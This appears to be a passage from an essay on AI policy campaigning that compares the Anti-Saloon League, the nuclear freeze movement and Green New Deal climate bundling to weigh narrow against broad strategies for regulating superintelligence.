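SB 53, its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act all began as laws about catastrophic risk. Widening a child-safety law might also take longer than the roughly five years Krueger expects before superintelligence. Britain took six years to get from its first proposals to the Online Safety Act, and the Act's main duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025.

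## What other campaigns gained and lost by carrying one issue or many

The state AI laws of 2025 and 2026 are too new to show whether they will last, but campaigns on other subjects have a longer record. In the United States, the Anti-Saloon League worked on one issue, the nuclear freeze movement made one demand, and supporters of a Green New Deal combined climate policy with jobs, housing and healthcare.

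### How the Anti-Saloon League won

Reformers in Oberlin, Ohio, founded the Anti-Saloon League in 1893. By January 1919 enough states had ratified a constitutional amendment that banned making, selling and transporting alcohol. According to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011), the league supported politicians who backed prohibition and campaigned against those who did not, regardless of their party or how much they drank.

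This let a small group of voters decide elections. Suppose 46 voters in 100 always choose the Republican, 44 always choose the Democrat and ten care only about banning alcohol. If the ten vote together, they pick the winner, so both candidates have a reason to promise a ban. The method works only if few opponents of a ban vote on that issue alone, and the league's opponents were weak and disorganised. In Ohio the league targeted 70 legislators and drove them all from office, then helped to defeat the governor in 1905.

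The league first sought laws that let towns and counties close their saloons. By 1913 nearly half the country's area was dry, though cities were harder to win. Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League* recounts that the league announced a campaign for a constitutional amendment that year. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but no popular vote. Many state legislatures also gave rural districts more seats than their populations justified, so prohibition could pass even if most Americans opposed it. Nobody knows whether they did, because there were no modern opinion polls. Smithsonian's *Model Moralist* calls the ban unpopular, while the title of History News Network's *How Did a Bad Idea Like Prohibition Ever Win Majority Support?* implies that most people supported it.

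Although the league had one issue, unions, industrialists, social reformers and African-American leaders all found reasons to support it. After the United States entered the First World War, the league argued that drink wasted grain and coal, and reminded people that the big brewers had German names. According to Humanities, the amendment probably would not have passed without the war. Ley and Clayton (2018), in *Constitutional Choices*, give the political parties a larger role. Alcohol divided both parties' supporters, and Ley and Clayton argue that the need to manage these divisions produced an amendment neither national party had endorsed.

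The Woman's Christian Temperance Union took a broader approach and pledged to "do everything". Its leader, Frances Willard, linked temperance to votes for women and to keeping children in school and out of work, according to a Macmillan history textbook. After her death the union concentrated on temperance. According to Humanities, the union brought millions of women into politics but made little progress towards prohibition. The league's record is better for someone who wanted only prohibition, but perhaps not for someone who also wanted women to vote.

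### Why prohibition did not last

Prohibition ended in December 1933, after less than 14 years. One problem was that its supporters had agreed to ban "intoxicating" drinks without agreeing on which drinks those were. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to enforce the amendment, included any drink with at least 0.5% alcohol. This ruled out ordinary beer and wine, a severity that surprised many people who had supported prohibition. The league's leaders had also insulted Catholics and immigrants, many of whom lived in cities, just as the country was becoming mostly urban.

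The league's opponents then organised around a single issue too. In *Repealing National Prohibition*, Kyvig (1979) describes groups that formed solely to oppose the ban. The two main parties had similar platforms on alcohol in 1928, but Kyvig found that they differed sharply in 1932, when the Democrats won by a landslide. The Depression also made the government keen to tax legal beer. Ley and Clayton add that members of Congress could at first reward supporters with jobs as prohibition agents, and became less enthusiastic about prohibition once civil service reforms stopped this.

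The league had won votes by pressure, which does not necessarily change minds. A legislator who votes for a ban because he fears one group may vote to repeal it when he fears another group more. However, a broader campaign could not have saved the law from smugglers or the many people who kept drinking. The women's suffrage movement also concentrated on one issue, and the amendment it won in 1920 is still in force. A narrow campaign can therefore produce a lasting law if people come to accept the result.

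### One demand against nuclear war

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wanted peace groups to unite behind two objectives: a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad. By December she had dropped the second objective, according to the historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups were already asking the United States to stop on its own, but Forsberg told them that most Americans would support a freeze if it applied to both countries.

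Voters soon supported the nuclear freeze. In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it approved it. Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that many of these towns chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. In June 1982 nearly a million people demonstrated in New York. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and in all but three of the cities and counties. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it that autumn, and support averaged 72% in polls in 1983.

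These referendums were advisory, so voters could support a freeze without giving anything up. Support also depended on Soviet participation. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) cited two decades of polls in which Americans opposed agreements that would leave their country weaker. In California, the actor Charlton Heston warned in a television advertisement that the Soviet Union would not honour a freeze. The measure passed there by only 52% to 48%, which suggests the national polls overstated how much support would survive a hard campaign.

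Politicians could also support a freeze without committing themselves to much. The House of Representatives first rejected an "immediate freeze" by two votes, according to Macmillan. In May 1983 it passed a weaker resolution by 278 votes to 149 (The Press, *N-freeze call fails to thaw Reagan*, 1983). It was not binding and left the two governments to decide "when and how" to freeze their weapons. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that autumn.

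Congress had been bolder in December 1982, when it delayed funding for the MX missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history and credited the freeze movement with it. But the delay lasted only a few months.

### Whether the freeze changed arms policy

White House records show that officials took the movement seriously. In April 1982 one aide warned that it was likely to dominate public debate "at the expense of virtually everything other than jobs". Another suggested the administration adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. That month Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", although members of his administration had talked about winning one. In 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained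 an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

Wittner believes the movement and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev together pushed Reagan and his successor into the most substantial disarmament in history. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, replies that Wittner gives the movement too much credit, because it had lost its force before Reagan's second term. Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's history *Dreams for a Decade*, also thinks such accounts exaggerate what protesters achieved. Reagan stationed new missiles in Western Europe against the movement's wishes, then gave them up in a 1987 treaty that also eliminated the Soviet missiles they were meant to counter. A freeze in 1982 would have kept the American missiles out of Europe but left the Soviet ones in place.

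Officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them. In *How to Save the World*, David S. Meyer, who studies social movements, therefore suggests looking for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. By that test, the freeze movement has a good claim to have changed Reagan's language, which shifted within weeks of two senators announcing a freeze resolution. Its claim to the treaty is weaker, because Reagan had already offered in 1981 to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and he could not get an agreement until Gorbachev came to power. According to the book review *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), the historian William Knoblauch also rejects both the view that activists forced Reagan into arms control and the view that they achieved nothing.

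### How fear of nuclear war faded from politics

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against missiles, which offered frightened people a different remedy. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, which made a deal with Moscow harder to defend. News coverage of the freeze fell quickly after 1983. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election. Meyer argues that antinuclear movements decline when governments seem to be dealing with the problem, so even a modest concession makes it harder to keep people protesting.

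The White House also tried to divide the movement by talking about abortion and school prayer. Catholic bishops and secular peace activists agreed on the freeze but not on abortion, and a memo circulating in the administration proposed "THE ABORTION ISSUE" as the answer to the bishops. It is unclear how well this worked, since a Gallup poll found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one. But opponents of a campaign with only one demand can still bring up other subjects that divide its supporters.

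The nuclear freeze campaign is the closest test of whether fear of annihilation can mobilise people, and fear clearly did mobilise them. Millions voted, signed petitions or marched against the threat of nuclear war, which had killed nobody since 1945. But fear was not their only motive. Peterson thinks the recession helped, because Reagan was cutting social programmes and increasing military spending while unemployment rose to 10.8%. The slogan of the huge New York rally was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", and some of the crowd may have come mainly to demand social spending.

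### Climate policy with housing and jobs attached

In 2019 American climate campaigners were trying the opposite approach, attaching climate policy to popular economic and social programmes to attract people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested this approach that summer on 2,476 Americans, using quotas and weights to make the sample representative.

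They ran two conjoint experiments, in which people choose between packages whose contents vary at random. In the first, each person saw three pairs of climate packages and picked one from each pair. A package might include a carbon tax, a social programme and an economic programme. Each package listed its cost to households and the government, and the party sponsoring it. Because the contents were random, the researchers could estimate how much each item changed the chance that people would choose a package. The table shows some of the results in percentage points.

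| Item in the package | Effect among all respondents | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 | No clear effect |
| Affordable housing | +11 | No clear effect |
| Unionised clean-energy jobs | +10 | No clear effect |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 | No clear effect |
| Free college tuition | +8 | Negative |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 | Negative |
| Retraining for fossil-fuel workers | +6 | No clear effect |
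| Energy bills up $35 a month instead of $10 | −12 | Negative |
| Energy bills up $55 a month instead of $10 | −21 | Negative |

Every social and economic programme made packages more popular overall, and most did so without lowering Republican support. The parties still disagreed when social policy was left out. In the second experiment, which compared only climate policies, closing coal plants by 2030 raised support among Democrats by nine points and lowered it among Republicans by about as much.

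However, respondents had to choose one package from each pair even if they disliked both. A Republican who opposed all climate policy might still have picked the one with affordable housing. So the 11 points do not show that 11 more people in 100 would vote for the package. They also do not show that anyone cared more about the climate, since the same people might have been just as pleased with a housing bill.

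Packages that cost the government $500 billion a year were nine points less popular than those that cost $100 billion. If adding housing raised the cost by that much, most of its 11-point gain would disappear.

Later research partly supports bundling. The same researchers reported in *Americans want green spending in federal coronavirus recession relief packages* that the public also wanted clean energy in the pandemic recovery. *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy* found that packaging popular measures with unpopular ones can raise support, but a more complicated package can draw attention to its costly parts. In the European survey on fuel taxes, by contrast, mentioning other crises lowered support, perhaps because it gave people more to worry about but no extra benefits.

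### From the Green New Deal to a partial repeal

Representative Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced a resolution for a Green New Deal in February 2019. It called for a rapid shift to clean energy together with guaranteed jobs, housing and healthcare. The Senate rejected it by 57 votes to none, with most Democrats voting "present". Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities had found in December 2018 that most Republican voters liked a description of the idea, but by April, after conservative media had attacked it, fewer than half did. People in a conjoint experiment don't hear such attacks, so the experiment may make bundles look less partisan than they become in politics.

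In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which put about $370 billion into energy and climate, mainly through tax credits, and also lowered drug prices and extended health-insurance subsidies. Democrats had started with a much larger bill. During the bargaining they gave up childcare, paid leave and housing but kept most of the climate money.

No Republican voted for the act, and the vice-president had to break a tie in the Senate. Senate rules were one reason the act combined so many subjects. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority, and the Senate gets few chances to pass one.

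Republicans repealed many of the act's climate measures in July 2025, less than three years later. They ended the tax credits for electric cars and home improvements and cut short those for wind and solar power, but largely kept support for nuclear power and batteries. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, kept its new power to negotiate drug prices. This popular health measure had helped the act pass Congress, but Republicans were still able to repeal the climate measures separately.

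Republican districts had received much of the new investment in clean energy. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to abolish all the credits, yet most of those still in the House voted for the 2025 bill. Local benefits may have saved some credits, but they did not outweigh party loyalty.

### Speed, durability and party

| Campaign | What it kept narrow | Main success | Time taken | What happened next | Party support |
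|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | The issue | Constitutional amendment, 1919 | 26 years from its founding, about five from its call for an amendment | Repeal in 1933 | Both parties |
| Nuclear freeze | The demand | House resolution, 1983 | About three years from Forsberg's published proposal | No freeze, but large arms cuts later | Some Republicans at first, then mainly Democrats |
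| Climate bundling | The alliance, mostly to Democrats | Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Three and a half years from the Green New Deal resolution | Partial repeal in 2025 | Democrats only |

The freeze and the Green New Deal seem to have succeeded much faster than the league, but Forsberg could draw on peace groups that had existed for decades, and climate campaigners had been lobbying Congress since the 1980s. Their successes were also more modest, since an advisory resolution or a budget bill is much easier to pass than a constitutional amendment.

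Support from both parties helped protect prohibition. Kyvig wrote that "partisanship was notably absent" when Congress approved the amendment in 1917, and the ban became vulnerable once the parties took opposite sides. But prohibition also lasted longer than the climate credits because repealing an amendment takes the same large majorities as passing one, while a new Congress can undo a tax credit with a bare majority, so the league's narrow focus explains only part of the difference.

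### The campaigns that nobody remembers

People who look to history for advice usually study campaigns that won. Suppose 100 campaigns have a single issue and 20 have many, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. Ten single-issue campaigns and two broad ones will become famous. An author who compares only these 12 will see that most were narrow and recommend a narrow focus, even though the number of issues made no difference to a campaign's chances. Studying the failed campaigns too would correct the mistake, but they have left fewer books, archives and proud veterans.

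Focusing on one issue was not enough without suitable allies and local conditions. The Prohibition Party, founded in 1869, had the same main cause as the Anti-Saloon League, but it ran its own candidates and never came close to power. The league itself failed in Maryland, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, where it attacked the Democratic Party, did not ally with local political bosses and could not adapt to a large German population. Its leader there, William Anderson, later became one of the most feared lobbyists in New York.

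Timing matters too. Meyer thinks changes in politics and policy explain the rise of antinuclear movements better than differences in their strategy. Some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but most of the time hardly anyone listens. In August 2023, a march to a weapons plant in Tennessee had much the same message as the protest that filled Central Park in 1982. It seems to have attracted only a couple of dozen people, even though the film *Oppenheimer* was in cinemas and nuclear powers still had about 12,000 weapons.

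A fairer comparison would follow every campaign that began on a subject in a given period, including those that collapsed within a year, and record how narrow each was before anyone knew the result. Meyer also warns against judging campaigns only by whether they win their stated demands, because even influential movements usually get much less than they ask for.

### Differences from AI

Unlike these older movements, campaigners against superintelligence have no past victims to point to. Prohibitionists could point to families that drink had ruined, climate campaigners can point to floods and fires, and the freeze movement had the survivors of Hiroshima, whose importance Trippenbach and colleagues stress. Parents whose children died after talking to chatbots can play a similar part in a campaign for child safety.

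AI campaigners may also have less time and stronger opponents than the league did. The league spent 20 years winning bans in towns, counties and states before it asked for a national one, and the brewers and distillers organised poorly against it. Krueger expects superintelligence in about five years, and AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on elections.
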